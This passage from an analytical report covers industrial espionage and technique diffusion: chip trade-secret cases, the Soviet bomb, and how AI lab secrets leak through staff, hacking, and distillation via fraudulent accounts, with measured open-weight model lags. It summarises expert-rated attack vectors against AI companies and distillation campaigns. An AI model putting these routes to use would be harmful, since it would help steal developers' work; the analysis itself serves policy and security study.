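The profits then grew fast. CXMT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 50.8 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), up 719 percent from a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026). Most of this growth came from a worldwide memory shortage. CXMT's prices rose about 57 percent from the previous quarter, while the amount of memory it shipped rose 11 percent. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's current main product still costs over 30 percent more per bit to make than those of its three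 larger competitors.

CXMT may now be moving beyond imitation. *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company plans to launch a server memory chip with a new cell design by the end of 2026. The design would shrink each memory cell from 6F² to 4F², where F is roughly the size of the smallest feature the process can make, so 50 percent more cells would fit in the same space. Samsung and SK hynix have so far only planned such a change. Nobody has yet confirmed CXMT's yields, so the announcement doesn't prove that it can make the chips economically.

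It is hard to say how much of this success came from theft. CXMT and Jinhua both started in 2016 with state money, a new factory and experienced engineers from abroad. CXMT kept its access to foreign equipment long enough to build its main production lines, while Jinhua did not, and this seems to have mattered more than any difference in what they took. But without Samsung's recipe, CXMT might have had to buy its equipment more cautiously and could have missed the shortage that made it rich.

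### The 2-nanometer case and ASML's engineers

In 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged several people with taking secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometer process, its most advanced. The secrets went to Tokyo Electron Taiwan, which sells chipmaking equipment to TSMC. A former TSMC engineer who had moved there repeatedly asked old colleagues for technical information between 2023 and 2025. Prosecutors said he wanted to help his new employer win more equipment orders.

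Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports that Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a ten-year sentence for one former TSMC employee and a six-year sentence for another in July 2026. Tokyo Electron Taiwan received a suspended penalty and had to pay TSMC 100 million Taiwan dollars. Its Japanese parent said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometer technology had reached anyone else.

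No stolen chip process went into production in this case. An equipment supplier already knows how its own machines work, and a few facts about the customer's requirements could help it adjust them. It doesn't need a chip factory or the rest of the process to use those facts, so a small leak can be more useful to a specialist than to a competing chipmaker.

China's work on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is a much harder test. EUV machines print the finest circuit patterns with 13.5-nanometer light. Only ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year. Some of the engineers worked under false names. The team took parts from older ASML machines and employed recent graduates to take components apart and reassemble them.

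The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. It lagged especially in precision optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. The government was targeting 2028 for working chips, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips.

If the Chinese team meets either date, it will have made the same progress in three to five years. Its members would have benefited from knowing the method works, from their experience at ASML and from two decades of progress by suppliers. But ASML's slowest work came after it built its prototype, when it had to make the machine reliable enough for a factory. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and its report describes hiring and reverse engineering, not a theft established in court.

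### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, far more than Park's 12 sheets. The material included reports on uranium enrichment and plans for a plant. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, copied that design.

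The design was particularly valuable because the Western Allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, leaving the Soviet Union short of it. A simpler bomb would have required a large amount of the rare isotope uranium-235, which was slow and expensive to separate from poor ore. Poor ore was good enough for making plutonium in a reactor, but a plutonium bomb works only with the more difficult design that Fuchs and Hall supplied.

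In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. This is his judgment rather than a calculation. If he is right, the spies saved two or three years, roughly a third to two-fifths of the time the project would otherwise have taken from August 1945, when Stalin ordered an all-out effort. Holloway attributes the project's success partly to strong Soviet physics and radiochemistry, which allowed Soviet scientists to understand and use what the spies sent.

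In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Michael Gordin is less sure that the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists had to check the stolen data laboriously, because it might have contained errors or deliberate falsehoods. They also had reason to think they could be killed if a test failed. Gordin still accepts that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty". Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so the spies probably saved some time, though perhaps less than Holloway estimates.

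Most of the four years went into making plutonium. The Soviet Union had to find and mine uranium, purify graphite, build reactors and extract the plutonium chemically. Its first experimental reactor started in December 1946 and its first production reactor in June 1948, and it did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until 1949. A complete drawing of the bomb could not have shortened this work much, though the stolen reports on reactors and materials may have spared the engineers some mistakes.

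The Soviet physicists had ideas for a better bomb before 1949 but tested the American design first because it was the safer choice. In 1951 they tested a design of their own that was lighter and considerably more powerful.

### Why modern weapons may be harder to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019) that such imitation has become much harder. In their view, the growing complexity of weapons has removed most of the advantage that latecomers are commonly believed to gain from copying the leader cheaply. As weapons include more components, there are more ways for one part to interfere with another. A country needs laboratories, testing facilities and experienced specialists to solve those problems. Without this absorptive capacity, it cannot use even a complete set of stolen plans.

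They also argue that around 1900 one gifted designer could understand most of a weapon, whereas a modern combat aircraft depends on knowledge spread across many teams and companies, much of which they have never written down.

Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts at imitation, a century apart. In 1906 Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought*, which made existing battleships obsolete. Germany had its first comparable ship in service by 1909, and its later ones were better than Britain's in some respects. Germany's steel, gun and shipbuilding industries already had most of the necessary skills.

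Gilli and Gilli's modern case is the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. China could draw on public information, foreign suppliers and extensive cyber espionage against American aircraft programs. Its J-20 still entered service only in 2017, and they judge that it fell well short of the F-22. Engines were a particular weakness. China had tried for decades to make a good jet engine, but the first J-20s flew with Russian ones. Turbine blades have to survive temperatures above the melting point of their own metal, and whether they do depends on small differences in how a company casts and cools them.

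Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh published critical replies in the same journal later in 2019. The argument compares two cases about a century apart, so it cannot separate the effect of complexity from the effects of everything else that changed. Imperial Germany was already a leading industrial country in 1906, whereas China began its program from much further behind. The J-20 also differs from the F-22 in size and probably in purpose, so the gap between the two aircraft is a poor measure of failed copying. China has since built the J-20 in large numbers and fitted it with Chinese engines.

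A delay of 12 years is still four times as long as Germany's. The comparison supports Gilli and Gilli's narrower claim that a country with stolen files must still build up skill. It is weaker evidence that this need will keep a determined country behind forever.

### When theft paid

The four best-documented recipients differed in what they had besides the stolen material:

| Recipient | Experienced people | Equipment and money | What it achieved |
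|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | More than 100 from TSMC, by TSMC's count | Ample at first, restricted later | Production in about two years, but five years behind TSMC in 2023 |
| Fujian Jinhua | About 300 engineers sent by UMC | Lost its foreign suppliers in 2018 | A pilot line, then closure |
| CXMT | Engineers from Samsung, Qimonda and other firms | Bought equipment at scale, with patient state funding | 18-nanometer production in seven years and a profit in nine |
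| Soviet bomb project | Strong physicists, but nobody from Los Alamos | Unlimited priority, but scarce uranium | A bomb in four years |

In the chip cases, the useful documents came with people who had worked with them. Park's notes could be short because he already understood the process, and another reader might have learned little from them. The Soviet project, however, managed without recruits from Los Alamos because its own physicists were nearly good enough to design a bomb themselves, and it could send questions back to its spies. Strong local scientists can therefore replace hired experts, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about lost design skill applies less to a country that has them.

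Equipment and money were harder to replace. Jinhua had engineers, and at least its partner had stolen files, but Jinhua closed when its suppliers left. CXMT survived nine years without an annual profit, which few private investors would have tolerated.

The recipients gained confidence as well as knowledge. CXMT could order a whole factory's equipment at once, and the Soviet leadership could commit to plutonium without first comparing several designs. Neither had to spend resources on hedging. Comparisons of technical ability do not measure this saving, but it may explain much of a theft's value to a recipient that already has capable staff.

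These cases are not a representative sample, because thefts that produced nothing rarely attract prosecutors and the most successful ones may never be discovered. Prosecutors and victims also have reasons to exaggerate what a secret was worth. For example, the figure of 5 trillion won for Samsung's loss in 2024 is the prosecutors' own estimate.

### How far AI resembles these cases

Stolen code is an exact copy, whereas CXMT's engineers had to make 615 physical steps work on their own machines. If the thief's engineers have to adapt the code to different chips, they can test a change in minutes. A change to a DRAM process takes months to test because a wafer has to pass through the factory.

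AI chips are also general-purpose. CXMT had to buy machines to suit the recipe, but a developer with a data center can run a stolen technique on the chips it already has, so it can begin as soon as it understands the technique. This makes a well-equipped AI developer more like the German shipyards of 1906, which already had most of what they needed, than like CXMT in 2016.

AI developers also need scarce hardware, but an embargo would probably affect them more slowly than it affected Jinhua. A chip factory needs a constant supply of parts, chemicals and expert maintenance from foreign companies, while AI chips that a developer already owns keep working for years with little outside help. An embargo would prevent the developer from expanding but would not stop its next training run. Chips rented abroad are more vulnerable, because the owner of the data center can cut off a customer at once.

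Gilli and Gilli's argument about complexity applies only partly to AI. A fighter is hard to build largely because of its materials and because its parts have to work together physically, and a stolen drawing does not convey the skill of making them. In AI, the corresponding parts are mostly code and data, so complexity mainly hinders a thief who has to change the system.

An AI technique also goes out of date much sooner. Samsung's 2016 process was still worth using in 2023 because customers still buy older kinds of memory. The bomb that the Soviet Union copied was four years old and still changed the balance of power. If an AI developer took even two years to absorb a stolen technique, its rivals would probably have moved on to better ones. A stolen AI technique should therefore help the thief sooner than a stolen chipmaking process would, but for less time.

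An AI developer that had seen a rival's full-scale results could skip many experiments and put most of its chips into one large training run, just as CXMT bought all its machines at once.

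## How techniques leave an AI lab

A rival could learn a developer's results from a conversation, a new employee, a copied file, an intrusion into the developer's computers, or the answers the developer's model gives users. These routes provide different mixes of ideas, code and skill, and the easiest route may not yield the most.

### What security experts consider feasible

In May 2025 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how an attacker might obtain an AI company's insights. Half attended a workshop in San Francisco and the rest contributed remotely. The study lists 44 attack vectors (ways to obtain an insight without permission) in nine categories.

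| Category | Vectors | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 3 | Using software flaws to control a machine |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Misusing the passwords and keys of legitimate users |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Defeating the system that decides who may see what |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding badly configured systems or less protected copies |
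| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software and leaks through AI tools |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, former employees |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Surveillance, eavesdropping, attacks on connected devices |
| Physical access | 9 | Entering buildings, taking devices, reading over a shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Compromised suppliers and outside software |

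RAND had already listed 38 of these vectors in an earlier study of model weights. Five of the six new ones involve watching people, drawing them into conversation or using former employees, because people can tell each other an insight but not the contents of a weight file.

The experts considered five levels of attacker. The weakest is an amateur with a few days and $1,000, and the strongest is a state operation with 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion. The experts rated using human sources as highly feasible at every level. They thought even the amateur could exploit exposed passwords or badly configured systems, since success depends mostly on the victim's mistakes.

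These ratings measure how feasible an attack is, not what it would yield. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the study pooled and converted to a five-point scale, so a high score means most of them thought an attack could work. Two vectors could get the same score even if one yielded a single remark and the other a company's whole repository. The panel was also better qualified to judge whether attacks would work than what they would yield, since three participants specialized in human intelligence and only one in AI research.

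### Talk and publication

Conversation mostly carries ideas. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues analyzed the workshop discussions, their category for insights as ideas covered both things someone could share in a 30-minute call and knowledge of what does not work.

At 150 words a minute, a 30-minute call carries about 4,500 words, or 26 kilobytes. Someone could read Dean's ten most important kilobytes of the month aloud in about 11 minutes.

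Someone who knows a lab's methods could explain in half an hour which ones worked at full scale and which failed, but not a whole training pipeline. The listener would still need engineers who can work out the rest.

Many such leaks are probably accidental. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers value openness, so a request for technical details can look like ordinary professional interest. They count casual conversations and conference presentations among the major risks, and technical controls do little to prevent leaks through either.

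A published paper can contain more detail than a conversation, but the company can review it first and leave out whatever still gives it an advantage. Publication also carries techniques from China to the United States. Any American developer can read how Moonshot kept the Muon optimizer stable while training Kimi K2.

A conversation usually leaves no record, so the absence of documented cases says little about how often techniques leave this way.

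### Staff who change employer

An engineer who moves to a competitor brings skill as well as ideas, and can answer questions for months. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so staff at the San Francisco laboratories can usually move at once, as many did when Meta recruited for its new division. People who move may use their general skill but not their former employer's secrets, and courts often struggle to separate the two.

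xAI brought the best-known dispute of this kind. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before he left for a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI as well, for allegedly poaching staff and encouraging them to steal source code and other secrets. A judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that suit in February 2026 because xAI had not shown any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

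xAI then filed a narrower complaint that focused on Li. It alleged that he had disclosed its training methods in a slide presentation while interviewing at OpenAI. Lin dismissed this version in June. Asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, she held, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Lin thought it would be "futile" to let xAI try again, as Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

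The ruling did not settle whether the slides contained secrets or whether anyone at OpenAI learned anything useful from them. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, notes that xAI never alleged that OpenAI had used stolen material. xAI would have had to prove such use if the case had continued, and the firm expects this to be one of the hardest questions in lawsuits over AI secrets.

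Korean prosecutors could compare CXMT's manufacturing steps with Samsung's, but a training technique may leave no sign in the finished model. To prove a theft, an AI company would probably need its rival's code and experiment records, which it cannot easily get without already having some evidence.

### Linwei Ding's files

Copied files contain code, settings and written records, but not the skill of the people who produced them. The best-documented theft from an AI developer is the Google case that Aschenbrenner cited.

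Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its supercomputing data centers. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, he transferred 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, to a personal account, according to government figures in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the documents covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

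Prosecutors said Ding began copying while Rongshu, a young Chinese company, was trying to recruit him, and that it offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by replicating and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

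In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing.

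On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500, while Business Today puts it at $25,000. In October the United States sanctioned the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus, three entities connected with it, and Zhisuan.

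The ventures appear to have achieved nothing with the files. Zhisuan was still being set up, and there is no public sign that it or Rongshu built a supercomputer or trained a notable model. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*). The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

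Park's 12 sheets of notes were apparently far more useful to CXMT, which had a factory and experienced engineers, than Ding's 14,000 pages were to Zhisuan. Even with Google's chip documents, a start-up like Zhisuan would still have had to adapt the designs, find a manufacturer and pay for a data center.

The Ding case is a weak test of what stolen AI techniques are worth. The documents concerned hardware and the software that runs it, which are much harder for a newcomer to use than a training method. An established Chinese chip designer might have gained much more from them. The FBI also ended Ding's venture early by arresting him in March 2024. Even so, about 22 months had passed since his first uploads, so he would have had ample time to pass the files to someone better equipped to use them.

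### Intrusion from outside

A hacker who gets into a developer's systems could take the same kinds of files Ding took, and possibly internal messages that contain some of the staff's relational knowledge, but could not ask the engineers what they meant.

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. No public evidence connects the theft to a rival's product.

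OpenAI told its employees and board about the intrusion in 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. It believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Outsiders first learned of the theft from a newspaper more than a year later.

Secrets are harder to defend against hackers than weights are. A company can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, but its researchers need access to techniques on their laptops, in shared documents and in chats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a company's internal AI tools may also leak secrets. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could show employees work they don't have permission to see.

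### Copying a model's behavior

A developer that sells access to its model also lets competitors learn from it. They can partly infer the model's design from its outputs and response times, and they can distill it by training their own model on its answers. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the leading American companies forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

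OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, and it repeated the accusation in a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives separate figures for each:

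| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it attributed the accounts to the three companies with high confidence, using technical data and help from other firms that had seen the same behavior. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. The White House has also accused China of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

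DeepSeek has denied part of OpenAI's accusation. When *Nature* reviewed DeepSeek's paper on the R1 reasoning model in 2025, the company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which may contain text written by other companies' models. The denial came before Anthropic's accusation and does not address Claude.

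Others dispute that distillation is theft. Fortune (2026) treated the accusation as a question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's position is awkward because in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

### Narrowing a lead without learning the secrets

DeepSeek's research shows how much a model can learn from another's answers. The company trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family in two ways. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought its score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, to 47 percent. Training the same starting model on about 800,000 examples instead, most of them generated using R1, brought the score to 72.6 percent.

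A model of that size therefore gained more from learning from R1's answers than from the type of training that had produced R1. Teaching it this way required no details of R1's reinforcement learning. A rival with limited compute might likewise gain more from a leader's outputs than from the leader's secret training methods, especially if those methods work best at large scale. DeepSeek cautioned that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

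DeepSeek's set of 800,000 examples is more than five times as large as the set of exchanges Anthropic attributes to the company, so those exchanges could probably improve a few skills but not account for a whole model. MiniMax's alleged total is about 16 times as large as DeepSeek's set of examples. But the counts alone don't show how much a model gained, because one exchange may be a short answer and another a long programming task.

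Distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher model's behavior. The student may learn to debug a program as the teacher does, but its developer learns nothing about how the teacher's developer filtered the data, stabilized the training run or chose the network design. The teacher's developer can therefore lose some of its lead even if none of its secrets leak.

How far distillation shrinks a lead depends more on the rival's speed than on the value of the leader's secrets. Suppose a rival needs two months to collect a new model's answers and two more to train and release its own. If its model is good enough to learn from those answers, the rival could stay about four months behind on the copied skills, whether the leader's techniques have a compute multiplier of 2 or 10. It would have to repeat the process for each new model. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during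 MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot distill an unreleased model, so distillation does not reduce a lead that a company keeps internal.

A developer can use a rival's model for reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria to provide rewards, and that distillers may also use a model to generate practice tasks. A model trained this way can try its own solutions and may sometimes outperform the one it learned from. The grades also reflect unwritten judgments about quality made by the grading model's developer, so anyone who can query that model can obtain some of those judgments.

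Besides leaked secrets and independent discovery, distillation could also explain the small gap between American and Chinese models. Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and uses this to defend export controls, which it has long supported. It has not published an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would be without Claude's answers. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those answers, and only the accused companies have what they need to do it.

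## How long a technique stays exclusive if nobody steals it

A secret stops giving its owner an advantage once a rival steals it, a rival finds it independently, or something better makes it obsolete. A rival who steals it therefore gains only the time left before it would have been rediscovered or become obsolete.

Count the months from the technique's discovery. Let S be the month in which a rival gets the stolen technique working, R the month in which the same rival would have had its own version working, and O the month in which a better technique replaces it. Then

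time gained by theft = min(R, O) − S,

or nothing if the result is negative. If R is 9 and O is 14, a thief who has the technique working in month 3 gains six months, and one who needs until month 8 gains one.

How much theft matters depends on how quickly secrets would lose their value without it. Suppose that every month a secret has a 10 percent chance of being rediscovered and a 5 percent chance of becoming obsolete. Half of such secrets stop giving their owner an advantage within 4.4 months. Adding a 5 percent monthly chance of theft shortens that to 3.3 months, so even perfect security would prolong the advantage only slightly. But if rediscovery and obsolescence each have a 1 percent chance a month, the same risk of theft cuts the half-life from almost three years to less than ten months. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on secrets lasting this long.

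A rival that finds a technique may also publish it, and then the secret is over for everybody. This happened with reasoning models.

### From o1 to R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a long chain of thought. It also published graphs showing that accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. The full o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 problems on average, while GPT-4o solved 12 percent.

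OpenAI withheld o1's learning algorithm, its training problems and the method for grading its answers. It also hid the model's raw chains of thought, apart from a few printed examples, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Outsiders could not tell whether o1 relied on an elaborate search through possible solutions or on a grader that checked each step.

Still, competitors learned from the announcement that the approach worked, roughly what it consisted of, and how large the reward was. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other athletes soon ran a mile in under four minutes once Roger Bannister had done so. Laboratories that had divided their effort among several ideas could now concentrate on one. Epoch AI's other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to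 reproducing within seven months, despite limited public information.

Competitors had also begun similar work before OpenAI announced o1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on test-time compute, the computing a model does while it answers. DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before o1.

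In GRPO the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a grader gives each one a reward r. The training program then calculates

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Because the answers are compared with one another, the developer does not need a second large network to estimate the expected reward.

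DeepSeek showed a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's, and published R1 with its weights and a paper on January 20, 2025. In the paper's R1-Zero experiment, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to the pretrained V3 model without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and its chains of thought grew longer without anyone asking for that, but they were hard to read and mixed languages.

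For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 more solutions and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks. It then retrained the V3 base model on all of them and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, about the same as o1.

### What is still disputed about R1

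About a week after the paper appeared, Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. This is unusually good evidence of rediscovery, because OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models at about the same time and had little reason to give it credit. Chen could compare the published method with OpenAI's own, but he could not know how DeepSeek had arrived at it. He also wrote only that DeepSeek had found "some" of the core ideas, so it may have missed others.

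DeepSeek has partly denied the distillation accusation, and it remains unclear how much the underlying model depended on text written by OpenAI's models. Analysts also disagree about when DeepSeek caught up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1's lag at 130 days, exactly the time between the o1 preview and R1's release. But R1 was still 12 points behind o1 on a composite of reasoning tests chosen by Cloutier and colleagues. An updated version closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after the preview.

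The exclusive period was probably longer than either figure, because OpenAI had been working on the method long before it released a product. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an internal project called Q*, and in July 2024 that the project had continued under the name Strawberry. A rival that stole the method on the day of o1's release would have had it just over four months before DeepSeek published it. A source inside OpenAI in November 2023 might have extended that lead to as much as 14 months, though Q* was reportedly solving only grade-school mathematics then and may have been far from the finished technique. Theft is most valuable before the victim has announced anything, because the announcement speeds up everyone else's search.

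### Current lags

Researchers cannot observe when a rival learns a technique, so they measure how long the rival takes to match a capability. Most compare closed models with open-weight ones. Since the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, this lag is also a rough measure of the gap between the United States and China.

Raschka measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and finding the first publicly available closed model that reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, and the overall leader was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

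The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon can hire from leading laboratories in its own country, and it has far more chips than Moonshot. Access to people who know the secrets evidently doesn't guarantee a short lag, although Amazon may have put less effort into an open model than Moonshot did.

The estimated lag is longer for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compares models on a version of Epoch AI's capability index that covers only hacking and related skills. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was released in March and scored 157, and GPT-5.5, which was released in April and scored 162. The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only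 a few tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a somewhat shorter lag in July. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was four months behind on short, single-skill tasks. It was almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. If the difference is real, open-weight developers copy individual skills faster than they learn to make a model persist through a long task.

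The table adds two general estimates, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from its later analysis of models released since January 2026.

| Date | Source | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
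| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability | About 3 months |

These figures come from different indexes and do not form a trend. AISI's earlier tests had put the cybersecurity lag at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. Cloutier and colleagues think gaps move in cycles, in which a laboratory makes an advance and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did. They find that open-weight models have taken about half as long to catch up in each new cycle as in the one before. They date the current cycle from November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 showed skill at long tasks with software tools, and catching up took 4.8 months. An average over a whole cycle hides the widest gap, which comes just after a new technique appears and matters most for the value of a secret.

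### What benchmarks may miss

The choice of index matters a great deal. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on a different index when it came out. That put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both on 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Judged by that index alone, Moonshot seemed to have practically caught up.

Developers can also train for well-known tests. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Part of that difference may arise because some companies that host open-weight models for testers run them badly. Cloutier and colleagues report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own composite score, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software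 Anthropic has built around it.

Release dates also understate the lead. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic may have held a finished model for about 114 days before releasing Fable 5. If a leader holds a finished model for 114 days and a rival matches it 93 days after its release, the rival is almost seven months behind in what it can build, assuming the rival releases its own model as soon as it is finished.

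A lag in capability also reflects both technique and compute. At the fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute used earlier, a 93-day lag corresponds to about a twofold difference in effective compute. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with less than half of Fable 5.1's compute, it got more out of each operation than Anthropic did, either through its own techniques or by learning from other models' outputs. Moonshot could then be ahead in technique despite being slightly behind in capability.

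### How fast the compute needed to catch up falls

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of more powerful AI, has tried to measure catching up in compute instead of time. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, published by its governance team in December 2025, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it identifies the first model to reach that score and each later model that did so with less compute than any before it. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly fall in the compute required.

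The compute needed to reach one score fell about twofold a year, while for another it fell about 30,000-fold. The median yearly drop is 16-fold, and a weighted average on a logarithmic scale is close to 60-fold. The author's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Dividing the logarithm of 10 by the logarithm of the yearly fall gives the time after which a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a known capability:

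| Yearly fall in compute required | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|
| 3x (older estimate for pretraining) | 25 months |
| 16x | 10 months |
| 20x | 9 months |
| 60x | 7 months |

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the result was driven by a few inefficient models, chiefly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, because almost any competent successor to them would look like a big improvement. When the author reran the analysis without those two, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold. Shah accepted that this part of his criticism was wrong.

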